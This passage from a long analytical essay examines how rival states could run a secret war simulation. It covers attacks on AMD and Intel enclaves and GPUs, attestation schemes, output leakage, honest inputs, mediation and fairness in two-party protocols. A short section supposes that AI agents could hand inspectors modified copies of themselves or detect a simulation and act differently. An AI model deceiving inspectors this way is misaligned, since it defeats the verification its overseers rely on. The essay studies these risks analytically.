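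AMD's keys depend on the firmware version so that a flaw in old firmware does not endanger machines with newer versions. In simplified form, the chip starts from a root seed s and derives the key material for version v as

K(v) = H(H(…H(s)…)), with 255 − v applications of the hash function H.

Hashing the key material for firmware version 10 gives the key material for version 9, but nobody can reverse the hash to get the material for version 11. The root seed, however, gives the material for every version, including ones AMD has not released yet. An attacker who has the seed can forge a report that claims any firmware version, so updating the firmware does not help.

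The attack starts from a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. Shen and Qin reported how to exploit it in January 2026, and AMD published a security notice in May. In April they reported that they had extracted the seed, and AMD replied that the extraction needed no action because it depended on the 2021 flaw. This answer is unconvincing for attestation, because AMD's protection against that flaw relied on users checking the firmware version, which an attacker can falsify with the stolen seed. The flawed start-up code is also a permanent part of the chip. Rivals should refuse all reports from Milan processors. They can recognise these reports because AMD certifies each processor family with a different key.

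In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covered two more attacks on SEV-SNP, this time on newer AMD chips. The first, *Mior* (2026), also needs only software. A malicious host makes the security processor's start-up checks pass while critical memory protections are still off. The host can then read and change a virtual machine's memory or forge attestation reports. The second, *SKYFALL*, which AMD registered as CVE-2026-40671, lets privileged software recover data that a protected virtual machine has left in the processor's cache.

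Intel's TDX also had serious flaws. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint review by Google and Intel, in which Google's team used its Gemini model to help analyse the code. The review found one flaw that let the hypervisor take over a protected virtual machine completely, and four that leaked the memory of the TDX Module, the firmware that manages the protection. Intel had fixed all five by the time the report came out, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers.

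The review focused on features added since the first version, which had made the module 34,862 lines of code longer. One feature lets a cloud company move a running virtual machine to another computer. Rivals running a single simulation would not need this feature, but they would still have to trust the module that contains it.

### Watching how the program runs

A host can sometimes learn an enclave's secrets without reading its memory or breaking any encryption. *OTRO* (2026) describes TDXRay, an attack on Intel's TDX in which the host tracked the memory locations used by a language model's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. The host reconstructed users' prompts from this pattern alone, with more than 90 percent similarity to the originals.

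In a wargame between language models, the prompts would be reports of what each side's forces can see. If A hosted the game, it could read B's reports turn by turn, even though B's data stayed encrypted. If B's agent tokenized its written orders again for a later turn, A might be able to read those too.

Intel replies in its *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the enclave can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance on side channels. This is a fair answer for rivals, who write or inspect the simulator themselves and can make it oblivious. But they must do this for every part that handles secrets, even minor steps such as splitting text into tokens, and accept the slowdown.

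### Graphics processors

An enclave for full-sized AI agents includes GPUs, which have their own weaknesses. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, like the H100, control which programs may read the GPU's memory but do not encrypt its contents. The agents' weights are therefore unencrypted in that memory, and their protection depends on the access controls working.

*GPUBreach* (2026) shows that access controls on a GPU can fail. It uses Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses memory so intensively that bits in neighbouring cells flip. A program that gained control of the GPU's memory this way captured another program's complete private key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. The other attempts failed mostly because the key was in memory for less than a millisecond, whereas an agent's weights would stay there for the whole game.

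The test used a desktop or workstation GPU setting, so it does not show that the attack would work in NVIDIA's confidential mode. The attack comes from another program on the same GPU, which in a private simulation could be A's agent. As a precaution, the rivals could give each agent its own GPU and accept only weights from each other, with the simulator supplying all the code to run them.

### What the makers promise

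AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no measures against TEE.fail, because physical attacks lie outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and it gave a similar reply to WireTap, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

AMD excludes physical access from its security promises, which is reasonable for an ordinary cloud, where it trusts the company with the hardware but not with the software. A hacker or a dishonest employee can take over the software remotely, whereas a physical attack requires someone to reach the running machine. Asad and colleagues argue that the recent attacks confirm that AMD was right to make this exclusion.

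The distinction disappears when one rival, A, is the host, because A then controls both the software and the hardware and has a motive to misuse them. The other rival, B, should first expect an attack that the makers exclude from their security guarantees.

AMD has narrowed the exclusion slightly. After BadRAM, an earlier attack that used $10 of equipment, the company added a start-up check for memory locations that can be reached at more than one address, and attestation reports now show whether the check was completed. But the Battering RAM device behaves normally at start-up and begins its attack later, as its builders told The Hacker News (2025).

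If A hosts the only machine, B should therefore assume that A can read everything B sends and may be able to choose the verdict. The equipment costs a few hundred dollars, too little to deter A when a war is at stake. The enclave may still delay A, but B cannot know for how long.

### Proving where the machine stands

Ordinary attestation shows that a genuine chip is running the right program, but not where the chip is. A could exploit this even if the rivals had agreed on a neutral site. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar found a way to divert a user's connection to a different, compromised machine without the user noticing. They tested seven methods of tying an attestation to the encrypted connection, and none prevented an attacker from relaying the attestation. The flaw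 affected a system that Meta built for WhatsApp.

Several schemes try to close this gap by having someone vouch for the machine:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a separate security chip | Intel TDX, in the prototype |
| AMD's cloud-provider key | A cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel |
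| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations | Machines with a chip identifier |

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) designed the first of these in *Proof of Cloud*. It links the enclave's report to a second report from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that the cloud provider certifies. Both reports must come from the same physical machine. When the rivals rent a whole server, the scheme also verifies the hypervisor, which would make software attacks such as *Mior* harder for the operator.

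The TPM adds about 300 to 550 milliseconds per report, which hardly matters for a simulation. It is also one more device to attack, and an attacker can tap the wires between it and the processor. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, drafted a defence for data centres in *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026).

The weakest assumption Rezabek and colleagues make is that the provider is a disinterested third party with too much business to lose. That may be true when the secret is a bank's customer data, but a government could order the provider to help it win a war, or offer it more than the business is worth.

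Sakurai's design, TEE Anchor, makes it easier to choose someone else to guard the machine. Every processor has a unique identifier, which the organisation guarding the machine records and signs. B then checks that the identifier in the attestation matches the signed one. The check takes about 5 milliseconds and needs no TPM. It also defeats most uses of a stolen key, because the chip maker's certificate ties each key to the chip it came from. If A has broken a chip in its own laboratory, B will reject that chip's reports.

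The scheme fails if A extracted the approved chip's key before the guards took charge, because A could then impersonate the chip from anywhere. Sakurai excludes attacks on the organisation's own machines and supply-chain tampering from the design, though the organisation can factory-reset Intel machines to replace information that an attacker might already have. A reset would not replace the seed in an AMD chip, which is built permanently into the hardware.

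The Proof of Cloud Alliance seems closest to what rivals need, because it does not require trusting a single organisation. Its members may inspect a machine in person or fit tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must approve the machine before it enters a shared register. Two rivals could do the same for a single machine, with a witness from each side and both signatures on the chip's identifier. The check itself would still take milliseconds, so the main expense would be the guards.

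### Dividing the secrets among several enclaves

Guards can take bribes, and a flaw in the chip may let A break into the enclave from outside the building. The rivals could therefore return to using several enclaves that run an MPC protocol on shares of the secrets, and have different parties hold them.

The protocol has to withstand malicious parties because *Mior* can change an enclave's memory, DDRop can feed it old data, and a stolen attestation key lets the host replace the program. If each rival hosts one of two machines running a maliciously secure protocol, the enclaves add little, because the protocol would keep B's secrets safe even on unprotected computers.

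Enclaves help more when outsiders hold the machines. With three outside custodians, the rivals can use a fast honest-majority protocol. A would have to corrupt two custodians, and each would still have to break an enclave. If A itself held one of the three machines, it would need to break only one more.

Using chips from different makers protects against flaws that affect only one of them. It does little against bus attacks, since TEE.fail and DDRop worked on both Intel and AMD. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance for each machine that A gets physical access and breaks it, and a 5 percent chance for each maker that A has a software attack that works on all its chips. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats all the events as independent:

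| Arrangement | Machines A must break | Chance that A reads B's secrets |
|---|---|---|
| One enclave | 1 | 14.5% |
| Three enclaves from one maker | 2 | 7.7% |
| Three enclaves from two makers | 2 | 8.4% |
| Three enclaves from three makers | 2 | 5.7% |
| Two enclaves from one maker | 2 | 6.0% |
| Two enclaves from two makers | 2 | 2.1% |

Three machines from two makers are slightly less secure than three from one. Two must share a maker, so a flaw in that maker's chips exposes the secrets, and a flaw in the other maker's chips leaves A with only one more machine to break. To avoid this, the rivals would need a third maker, but Sakurai had to test the Arm version of TEE Anchor on an emulator because no production hardware was available. Two enclaves, one from Intel and one from AMD, give the best protection in this example, but they require a much slower protocol that tolerates a dishonest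 majority.

In the three-satellite test described earlier, that kind of protocol took about a thousand times as long. Full-sized language models would be too slow even with an honest majority. PUMA, the three-party system compared earlier, takes minutes per token and protects only against semi-honest parties.

Splitting the secrets therefore loses the speed that made enclaves attractive, and the rivals would have to go back to numerical models or small imitations of their agents. To run the full agents, they need one enclave that holds everything, and B's safety then depends on the people guarding that enclave.

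## What the verdict itself gives away

Even with the ideal functionality, each rival can combine the verdict with its own private input to draw conclusions about the other side. Better cryptography or hardware cannot reduce this output leakage. Rivals can reduce it only by changing what they ask the simulation or limiting how often they ask. *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (Ah-Fat and Huth, 2018) points out that cryptographers call this leakage acceptable and have therefore largely ignored it.

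### How much one verdict reveals

Researchers usually measure leakage in bits of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose A thinks B's strength score is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 16,384. A's uncertainty is then log₂ 16,384, or 14 bits, and each bit that A learns halves the number of possible scores.

In the running example, A's score is 10,000. Of B's possible scores, 9,999 are lower and the other 6,385 are at least as high. When A learns that it would lose, 6,385 possibilities remain, so it has gained log₂(16,384/6,385), or 1.36 bits. If it had won, it would have gained 0.71 bits. Weighting these figures by how likely each verdict is gives an average of

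0.61 × 0.71 + 0.39 × 1.36 = 0.96 bits.

The average can conceal a much worse case. If A's score were 16,000, A would nearly always win, and the average leak would be only 0.16 bits. But if A lost, it would learn that B's score was one of the top 385, a gain of 5.4 bits. Galois, a software company, describes its tool for estimating leakage in *Measuring the Privacy of Computations* and gives a similar example. Ten people each secretly enter a number from 0 to 4 and learn the total. On average the total leaks 5.4 of the 23.2 bits they entered, but a total of 0 reveals all ten numbers. B should therefore check the most revealing verdict it might face as well as the average.

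### Percentages reveal more than winners

Suppose the verdict is instead A's probability of winning, p, and the simulation sets p equal to A's share of the two sides' total strength. In the example, p is 10,000/20,880, or about 0.4789. A knows its own score, so it can calculate B's:

10,000 × (1 − p)/p = 10,880.

Rounding the probability hides part of B's score:

| Verdict | What A sees | Scores B could have | Bits A gains |
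|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger side only | B | 6,385 | 1.4 |
| Nearest 10 percent | 50% | 4,041 | 2.0 |
| Nearest percent | 48% | 434 | 5.2 |
| Nearest tenth of a percent | 47.9% | 43 | 8.6 |
| Nearest hundredth of a percent | 47.89% | 4 | 12 |
| Nearest thousandth of a percent | 47.893% | 1 | 14 |

The rivals probably don't need much precision. In Fearon's model, if war would do each side damage worth 0.1 of the prize, both prefer any split within 0.1 of p to fighting. They could divide the range of probabilities into five equal bands and settle at the middle of the band, which is never more than 0.1 from p. A would then get 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent. In this example, A would get 50 percent and learn only that B's score was between 6,667 and 15,000, which is about 1 bit of information. Averaged over all of B's possible scores, the five-band verdict leaks 1.7 bits.

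This makes the settlement less fair, because one side can receive up to 0.1 of the prize less than it would from a split at exactly p. At the edge of a band, that side gains nothing by settling, so slightly narrower bands would be safer. Rivals who expect a more destructive war can use wider bands and reveal less.

The rivals could reveal even less by simulating the war once, with random numbers that neither side sees, and announcing only the winner. A wins this draw with probability p. Since luck largely decides the result, A learns only about 0.1 bits of information from it on average. But the whole prize then depends on one draw, and a risk-averse rival may refuse those terms. The rivals must also avoid repeating the draw, because they could estimate p to within about 5 percentage points from 100 results.

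### When the total is safe but its parts are not

B may not mind if A learns B's score, as long as A doesn't learn how B achieved it. A score of 10,880 could mean 800 units with an effectiveness of 0.017, 400 units with an effectiveness of 0.068, or many other combinations. But if A has already counted 800 units in satellite pictures, A can work out their effectiveness from the exact score.

Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, measured how well a total hides its parts. They studied average salaries, which employers in Boston had computed with MPC to investigate the gender pay gap. If only two people take part, each can subtract their own salary from the total and get the other's. Other participants, whom the researchers call spectators, make this harder. If the salaries are independent and follow the same bell curve,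 the total reveals

½ log₂((n + 1)/n) bits

about one person's salary when there are n spectators. That is half a bit with one spectator, 0.13 bits with five and 0.03 bits with 24. The results for other distributions, including one fitted to real salaries, were very similar.

Suppose B's strength is the sum of 50 independent contributions of similar size, one from each kind of weapon. By extrapolation, even if A learned the exact total, it would gain only about 0.015 bits about any one weapon. But a contribution that A already knows does not help hide the others, because A can subtract it. If A's spies have measured 49 of the weapons, A can calculate the fiftieth exactly from the total.

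Comparing two totals can also reveal one of their components. If B adds one new missile between two simulations and changes nothing else, the difference between its scores is the missile's contribution. Baccarini and colleagues found that two salary calculations reveal the least when half of the spectators change between them. The second calculation then reveals about 30 percent as much about a participant as the first. Rivals who want a new verdict after an arms build-up should therefore wait until many of their forces have changed.

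Even a one-bit verdict can reveal a specific weakness to a rival that knows almost everything else. In the running example, A's score is 6,000 from its guns plus 20,000 times the share of its missiles that B's interceptors let through. If A already knows that B's score is 10,880 and the verdict is that A would win, A can infer that more than 24 percent of its missiles get through. It then has good reason to look for a gap in B's defences.

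The number of bits leaked is also a poor measure of the harm. In the earlier example of the army with a weak point in one of two places, a sneak attack gains 0.1 if country 1 picks the right place and loses 0.2 if it picks the wrong one. The attack has a positive expected gain once country 1 is more than two thirds sure of the place. Moving from even odds to two thirds takes only 0.08 bits, so a leak that small about the weak point could do more damage than all 14 bits of a strength score. One of Ah-Fat and Huth's measures, g-entropy, accounts for this by using how much an attacker expects to gain from its best guess.

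Of the cases where leakage has been measured, the closest to a military one comes from another DARPA research programme. Countries around the Pacific want to plan disaster relief together without disclosing where their ships are or what they can do. They enter each ship's location, size, draft and top speed into an MPC program, which produces a schedule for delivering aid. Galois calculated that the schedule would leak an average of 9.1 of the 148.75 bits of private information. The company says this figure may not be much use by itself, and that the tool used to calculate it is more useful for comparing ways of planning the schedule. It also drew a map of where a ship could still be once the schedule was known, which is probably more useful to an admiral than a number of bits.

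Rivals could compare possible verdicts for a war simulation in the same way, but they would probably have to estimate the leakage. General methods for measuring it exactly do not scale to large ranges of inputs, according to *Two and Three-Party Digital Goods Auctions* (2020).

### A satellite that could work out another's secret

In the collision-avoidance task that Brandon and colleagues timed, the output would have exposed the very secret that the protocol was meant to protect. The approaching satellite, the chaser, receives three numbers that control its thrusters. The satellite it must avoid, the object, has a secret matrix N, whose three nonzero entries describe its sensors. The part of the calculation that steers it away from the object is

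−(2ψ/σ) × exp(−rᵀNr/σ) × Nr,

where r is the object's position relative to the chaser, which both can observe, and ψ and σ are the chaser's height and width. The chaser knows everything in the calculation except N, so it can work backwards:

1. It removes its own contributions from the answer, which leaves the expression above.
2. It divides out r and 2ψ/σ. This leaves the three entries of N, all multiplied by the same unknown factor, so the chaser already knows the ratios between them.
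3. The unknown factor is the exponential, which itself depends on N. The chaser tries different values until the factor and the entries are consistent.

Brandon and colleagues' remedy is to add random noise to the less important binary digits of each number before the chaser receives it. If the noise starts six digits below the leading one, it changes the number by at most about 1.6 percent. They consider errors of 1 to 5 percent acceptable in orbit, because some thrusters are no more accurate than that.

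The noise prevents the chaser from recovering N exactly, but the chaser can still estimate it with an error proportional to the noise. That error may be enough to hide a sensor's exact design, but it would not hide roughly how good the sensor is, which may be all a military rival wants to know.

Noise would protect a war verdict much as rounding does. If the simulator added a random error of up to one percentage point to A's 47.89 percent, A could narrow B's score down to about 870 values. Ah-Fat and Huth replace the original function with a randomised one and look for the noise that gives the most privacy for a given loss of accuracy. Their later paper, *Protecting Private Inputs* (2020), develops a method for uses such as auctions and electronic voting, which cannot tolerate large errors. Rivals would also need to limit the error, because an error larger than the cost of war could produce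 a settlement that one side would rather fight than accept.

Brandon and colleagues rejected differential privacy, the standard way to protect people in a database, because it is designed to hide one record among many and the object supplies only a single input. The same objection applies to simulating a war. Differential privacy requires that changing one record multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. If B's entire private input is one record, the verdict must be almost as likely when B has no army as when it has an overwhelming one. With ε set to 1, a verdict naming the stronger side would have to be wrong 27 percent of the time. Few rivals would let such an unreliable verdict decide who gets a territory, even though it would leak only 0.15 bits in the running example.

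Brandon and colleagues leave open how much their calculations reveal when satellites run them repeatedly. This matters because such programs normally run every few minutes. If each run adds new noise, the chaser can average the results, and 100 runs reduce the error to about a tenth.

### Repeated runs

Repetition is even more dangerous if A can choose what it enters. Each verdict leaks only one bit, but A can then find B's exact score in 14 runs by halving the range each time, as B could with the insecure oblivious transfer.

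*McFIL* (Zinkus, Cao and Green, 2023) automates this kind of attack. The software takes a description of the circuit and looks for the input that will rule out as many candidate secrets as possible, whatever the result. It then enters that input, removes the secrets that don't fit the answer, and repeats. Given Yao's millionaires' problem with a 64-bit secret, it rediscovered this halving strategy without hints and found the secret in 85 runs on average, against an ideal of 64.

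The tool also broke the basic form of dual execution, in which each party garbles a circuit for the other. A cheating party can garble a different circuit and learn one bit about the other party's input from whether the results match. The tool needed 35 runs on average to recover a 12-bit secret this way.

These circuits were tiny compared with a war simulation, and the search becomes much harder as the circuit grows. Rivals should still try such tools on their simulator before they use it, because each side can be sure that the other will try them too.

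Refusing a second run with the same rival may not be enough to prevent repetition. Zinkus and colleagues warn that an honest party may run a protocol with several others without realising that they are working together. If B runs separate simulations with A and two of A's allies, the three can enter scores they have agreed on and pool the verdicts. A limit on runs therefore has to cover everyone who might share results with A. With a limit of three one-bit verdicts, A and its allies can learn at most 3 of the 14 bits on average, but the rivals may have no runs left when a new crisis begins.

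A more flexible limit tracks what the other side could already know. *What's the Over/Under?* (Sweet, Calderón Trilla and colleagues, 2018) describes a coordinator who needs ships to evacuate an island. The coordinator asks whether each ship is nearby and can carry at least a certain number of people. Capacities range from 0 to 1,000, so about ten well-chosen questions could reveal a ship's exact capacity. The paper's defence is to estimate what the coordinator would believe after each possible answer, and to have the ship refuse the question if any of those answers would make the secret too easy to guess. The decision does not depend on the true answer, so a refusal reveals nothing.

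This defence works less well between rivals, because the question includes A's secret score. If the protocol refused to compare the scores, B would learn that A's score was one of those that would have revealed too much. Fixing the number of runs avoids this problem.

The rivals can also fix their inputs before the first run. Each commits to its input with a hash, as in the SPDZ check, and the circuit rejects any input that doesn't match. A can then repeat the comparison as often as it likes but will always get the same verdict. By the gate counts given earlier, checking a SHA-256 hash would add less than 5 megabytes of garbled tables for each side, which is far more than the comparison itself needs but still very little.

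Commitments must expire because real forces change, and each new commitment gives A another chance to choose its input. The rivals could, for example, allow a new commitment only once a year, but the verdict would then be up to a year out of date. A commitment also does not show that the first input was true.

### A mediator that blurs its proposals

Leakage can cause a war as well as expose secrets. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, point out that countries learn about each other while they negotiate and can still choose to fight afterwards. A strong country that discovers its opponent is weak may reject a settlement it would otherwise have accepted. Hiding some of the result can therefore make peace more likely.

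*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies how a mediator can do this. Two countries dispute a prize worth 1, and each knows whether it is strong or weak but not whether the other is. Each privately tells the mediator its strength, and may lie. The mediator then proposes a split, which either country can reject, or withdraws and lets them fight.

Suppose war destroys a fifth of the prize, a strong country always beats a weak one, and each country has a 70 percent chance of being strong. A strong country gets 0.8 by fighting a weak one and 0.4 on average by fighting another strong one. Without further information, it expects 0.52 from war, so it rejects an equal split.

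If the mediator's proposals reveal who is weak, the mediator has to offer a strong country 0.8 whenever the other country is weak. This tempts weak countries to claim to be strong. To deter them, the mediator must withdraw in six out of seven cases when both countries claim to be strong, and the overall chance of war is 42 percent.

The mediator can do better by blurring its proposals. When one country is strong and the other is weak, it offers the strong one 0.8 two thirds of the time and an equal split the rest of the time. A strong country that receives an equal offer can't tell whether its opponent is weak. It puts the chance of that at one in four, so it expects

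0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5

from war and has no reason to reject the offer. The gain from lying is also smaller, because a country that claims to be strong no longer always gets 0.8 from a weak opponent. The mediator therefore has to withdraw in only four out of seven cases when both claim to be strong, which reduces the chance of war to 28 percent. Hörner and colleagues prove that the best mediator of this kind prevents as many wars as an arbitrator who can enforce its decisions.

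A private simulation could take the mediator's place, since it can keep both reports secret and output only the blurred proposal. Committing to withdraw, as the mediator must, is harder. In the example, the mediator withdraws only when both countries have reported that they are strong, so each can infer the other's report from the withdrawal. Both would then rather split the prize equally than fight. If countries expect to make that deal after a withdrawal, the withdrawal no longer deters weak countries from lying. A program can withhold a proposal automatically, but it cannot stop the rivals from talking to each other afterwards.

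Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested the theory on human subjects, using a computer that followed the best mediation rule. People were more honest with the computer than with each other, especially about being weak, but they did not reach peace more often. One reason was that under the blurred rule, if even a few weak players claim to be strong, a strong player who receives an equal offer does slightly better by fighting.

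A designer could leave a margin for this. In the example above, the mediator could offer an equal split in 30 percent of unequal cases rather than in a third of them, and withdraw slightly more often when both sides claim to be strong. A strong country would then still accept an equal offer if up to about a tenth of weak countries lied. The chance of war would rise from 28 to 29 percent.

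## False inputs, early exits and unequal delivery of the verdict

A mediator has to reward weak countries for honesty because it cannot check what they report, and neither can a private simulation. MPC computes the verdict correctly from whatever the rivals enter. If the simulation only compares two finished strength scores, B can enter 16,000 whatever its true score is and beat A's 10,000. In a more detailed simulation, B can understate a weakness. The gap in B's interceptors described earlier lets through half of A's missiles, which should give A the victory, but B wins if it enters a fifth instead.

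If the winner gets the territory, a rival never does worse by entering a higher score. Both would therefore enter the highest score the circuit accepts, and the verdict would depend only on the rule for ties.

### Functions that reward honesty

In *Non-cooperative computation*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005) asked when self-interested agents would enter their true inputs. Each agent sends one input to a trusted centre, which computes a function and announces the result. Each agent wants above all to know the true result, and secondly wants the others to get it wrong. A function is non-cooperatively computable if no agent can do better by lying while the others are honest.

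The majority function passes this test. Suppose three agents want to know which bit most of them hold. An agent that holds 1 but reports 0 will get the answer 0 whether the others both hold 0 or hold one of each. The true majority is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the liar can't tell what the true majority is.

Parity, which tells the agents whether the number of 1s is even, fails because a lie always reverses the announced answer. The liar can reverse the answer back to get the correct one, while everyone else believes the wrong result.

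Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that a yes-or-no function of bits can fail in only one other way. An agent may already know the answer from its own input, so it loses nothing by lying. For example, an agent that holds 0 knows that the AND of all the bits is 0, and it can report 1 to mislead the others. With only two agents holding one bit each, every function that depends on the inputs fails in one of these two ways.

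Comparing 14-bit scores almost passes this test. If A has a score of 10,000 but enters 12,000 and wins, B's score could be 9,000 or 11,000, so A does not know whether its true score would have won. Only a rival whose score is at one end of the range can lie and still know the true verdict, because it knew the verdict already.

Small payments can remove that temptation. In the AND example, the centre could pay a little to anyone who reports 0. An agent that holds 0 gains by reporting it, and the payment is too small to persuade an agent that holds 1 to lie and lose the right answer. Payments cannot make agents report honestly for parity unless their inputs are correlated, in which case the centre can judge each report by the others.

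All this assumes agents who mainly want the truth. That might describe rivals who run a simulation for advice, but not rivals who will use the result to divide a territory. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, point out that a senator cannot lie when she votes, because whatever she says is her vote, but she can lie to a colleague who asks how she intends to vote. A war simulation combines the difficulties of both situations, because the rivals' reports can be false and also decide who gets what.

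McGrew, Porter and Shoham extended the analysis to agents who also want to hide their own inputs and learn those of others. They worked through all 24 ways an agent could rank the four goals. But all four goals concern who knows what, so the analysis does not include a desire to win.

### Evidence, inspections and penalties

The rivals could require evidence for each input. Suppose B's test ranges record how many missiles its interceptors stop, and each measuring device signs its data with a built-in key. B enters the data and the signatures, and the circuit checks the signatures without showing either to A. B then can't alter the data after the test. But B probably owns the devices, so it may be able to extract the keys or stage an easy test. Inspectors could install the devices instead, though B would have to trust that the devices send nothing to A. Sensors also can't measure what B's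 commanders plan to do.

A commitment made in peacetime, as described in the previous section, stops B from changing its input during a crisis, but B can still commit to false figures. Random inspections would make this riskier. Suppose B commits separately to figures for 50 weapons, and A then picks five for neutral inspectors to examine. If B has exaggerated the figures for 10 of the 50, the inspectors will miss all 10 about 31 percent of the time. If B forfeits a deposit and loses whatever the lie would have gained if the inspectors catch it, the deposit must be worth at least 0.45 times that gain to deter B. B also gives up some secrecy, because a weapon with a hidden flaw has a one in ten chance of being inspected.

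Penalties depend on someone discovering the lie. A war would test B's claims, but a successful settlement prevents the war. The rivals could agree to open their old commitments after ten years, when the secrets are out of date, but by then B may be strong enough to refuse to pay.

Kong and colleagues reward honest answers that nobody can check. In their example, two hospitals sell labels for the same medical images, and MPC computes the payment without revealing the labels. Their pay rises with how often they agree about the same image and falls with how often one hospital's label for an image matches the other's label for a different image. Suppose two of four images are benign and two are malignant. If both hospitals label all four correctly, they agree on every image and match on a third of the pairs of different images, so each scores 1 − 1/3, or 2/3. If both label everything benign,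 they agree on every image but also match on every pair of different images, so each scores 1 − 1, or zero.

A could compare its spies' estimates of 50 weapons with B's reports in the same way. But the method needs several similar questions on which both sides have information, and A has none about a weapon it has never heard of. Unlike the hospitals, which have no stake in whether an image is benign, B may also gain a territory by exaggerating, and the payment for honesty would have to outweigh that gain.

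### Copies that may be fakes

If the rivals are AI agents, their most important input may be the agents themselves. Some researchers hope that advanced AIs will reassure each other by handing over copies of themselves for inspection. But B could hand over a modified copy that looks more formidable, or more committed to keeping its promises, than the agent that would really fight. Research on agents that read each other's code has mostly assumed that the code is genuine.

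Attestation does not solve this problem, because it cannot show that B would use the same program in a war. A could ask to inspect the machines B normally runs on, but B might keep another version offline. If a neutral company hosted B, it could sign a hash of B's weights, and the simulator could accept only weights that match. The company would still have to be sure that B did not run anywhere else. Even a genuine copy may detect that it is in a simulation and behave differently.

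### Stopping after seeing the verdict

Even if both inputs are true, one rival usually learns the verdict first and can quit before the other learns it. With secret sharing, for example, the party that receives the other's last share first can withhold its own. Fairness guarantees that either both parties receive the verdict or neither does. The usual security standard for two parties, security with abort, does not require fairness. *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* (Moran, Naor and Segev) describes the ideal functionality for this standard, where a trusted agent gives the result to the corrupt party, who then decides whether the honest party gets it too.

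If B stops only when it sees that it would lose, A can infer from the interruption that A would win. But connections also fail by accident, and B can claim that this one did. *Fairness in an Unfair World* (Choudhuri, Green and colleagues) gives the example of a bidder who learns that she has lost an auction, claims that the network failed, and tries again with a bid just above the winning one. B could likewise ask for a new simulation and enter a higher score. B may also want to stop if the verdict is that it would win by attacking now, so that A does not find out.

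### Why two parties cannot always be fair

Cleve proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (1986) that no protocol can prevent this in general. The proof is about two parties who toss a coin by exchanging messages over r rounds. In each round, A sends a message and B replies. If one party quits, the other must still settle on a result, called its default result, using the messages it has received so far.

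Before the first message, the two defaults are independent, so if both are fair they match half the time. After the last message they always match. The 2r messages together raise the chance of a match from a half to 1, so at least one must raise it by 1/(4r) or more.

Suppose A is about to send that message and wants B's result to be heads. A works out its own default, then quits after sending the message if the default is heads, or before sending it if the default is tails. The message makes B's default more likely to match A's, so A sends it only when a match would help. This strategy, or the same one aimed at tails, shifts B's result by at least 1/(8r). Cleve's exact bound is 1/(8r + 2), which also covers the case where B's default is biased from the start. A needs no more computing power than an honest party, so stronger encryption does not prevent this.

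The result also rules out any protocol that fairly computes the XOR of two secret bits, because two parties could use it to toss a fair coin by each entering a random bit. It applies equally when evenly matched rivals simulate a war once with shared random numbers and give the winner everything, since that is a coin toss.

For a coin toss, however, Moran and colleagues found a protocol that limits the bias to about 1/(4r) over r rounds, within a factor of two of Cleve's bound. With 1,000 rounds, a party that quits early could shift the odds by only about 0.025 percentage points. The protocol chooses a secret round at random. The parties learn nothing about the result until that round, and quitting afterwards can't change it.

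### A fair way to compare two scores

*Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) showed that two parties can fairly compare numbers from a small range. Until then, cryptographers had believed for two decades that Cleve's theorem ruled out fairness for every function of interest.

1. A and B use an ordinary protocol to prepare 16,384 sealed messages for each of them, one for each possible score. A's message number 10,000 contains the verdict, because that is A's score, and so does B's message number 10,880. All the others are blank. Each message is split into two shares, one for each rival, and authentication codes prevent either from altering its share.
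2. In round k, B sends A the missing share of A's message number k, and A then does the same for B.
3. If A stops in round k and B has not yet seen the verdict, B works out who would win if A's score were k.

Suppose A reads in round 10,000 that it would lose, and stops. B assumes that A's score is 10,000 and correctly concludes that B would win. A would also gain nothing by stopping in a later round k instead. If B's score is below k, B has already seen the verdict. If B's score is k or more, it is also at least as high as A's true score, so B correctly concludes that it would win. If A stops before round 10,000, A has learned nothing, and B gets the same answer as if A had entered a lower score.

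The number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of possible scores. With 16,384 rounds of two messages each, at 50 milliseconds per message, the comparison takes about 27 minutes. Rounding the scores to 7 bits would cut this to 13 seconds, but 32-bit scores would take more than 13 years. A fair protocol can still let one side learn the verdict first. Here, A reads it 880 rounds, or 88 seconds, before B.

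The protocol works for any yes-or-no function with few possible inputs, unless it contains an "embedded XOR", meaning that each side has two inputs for which the function behaves like XOR. Battle plans can easily create one. Suppose A attacks in the north or the south, B defends one of them, and A wins if it attacks the undefended place. If this choice is the whole war, the function is XOR and no protocol can compute it fairly. Gordon and colleagues found another protocol for some larger functions that contain an embedded XOR. *Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions* (Asharov, Beimel and colleagues, 2014) later addressed which yes-or-no functions two parties can compute fairly.

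### Remedies when survival is at stake

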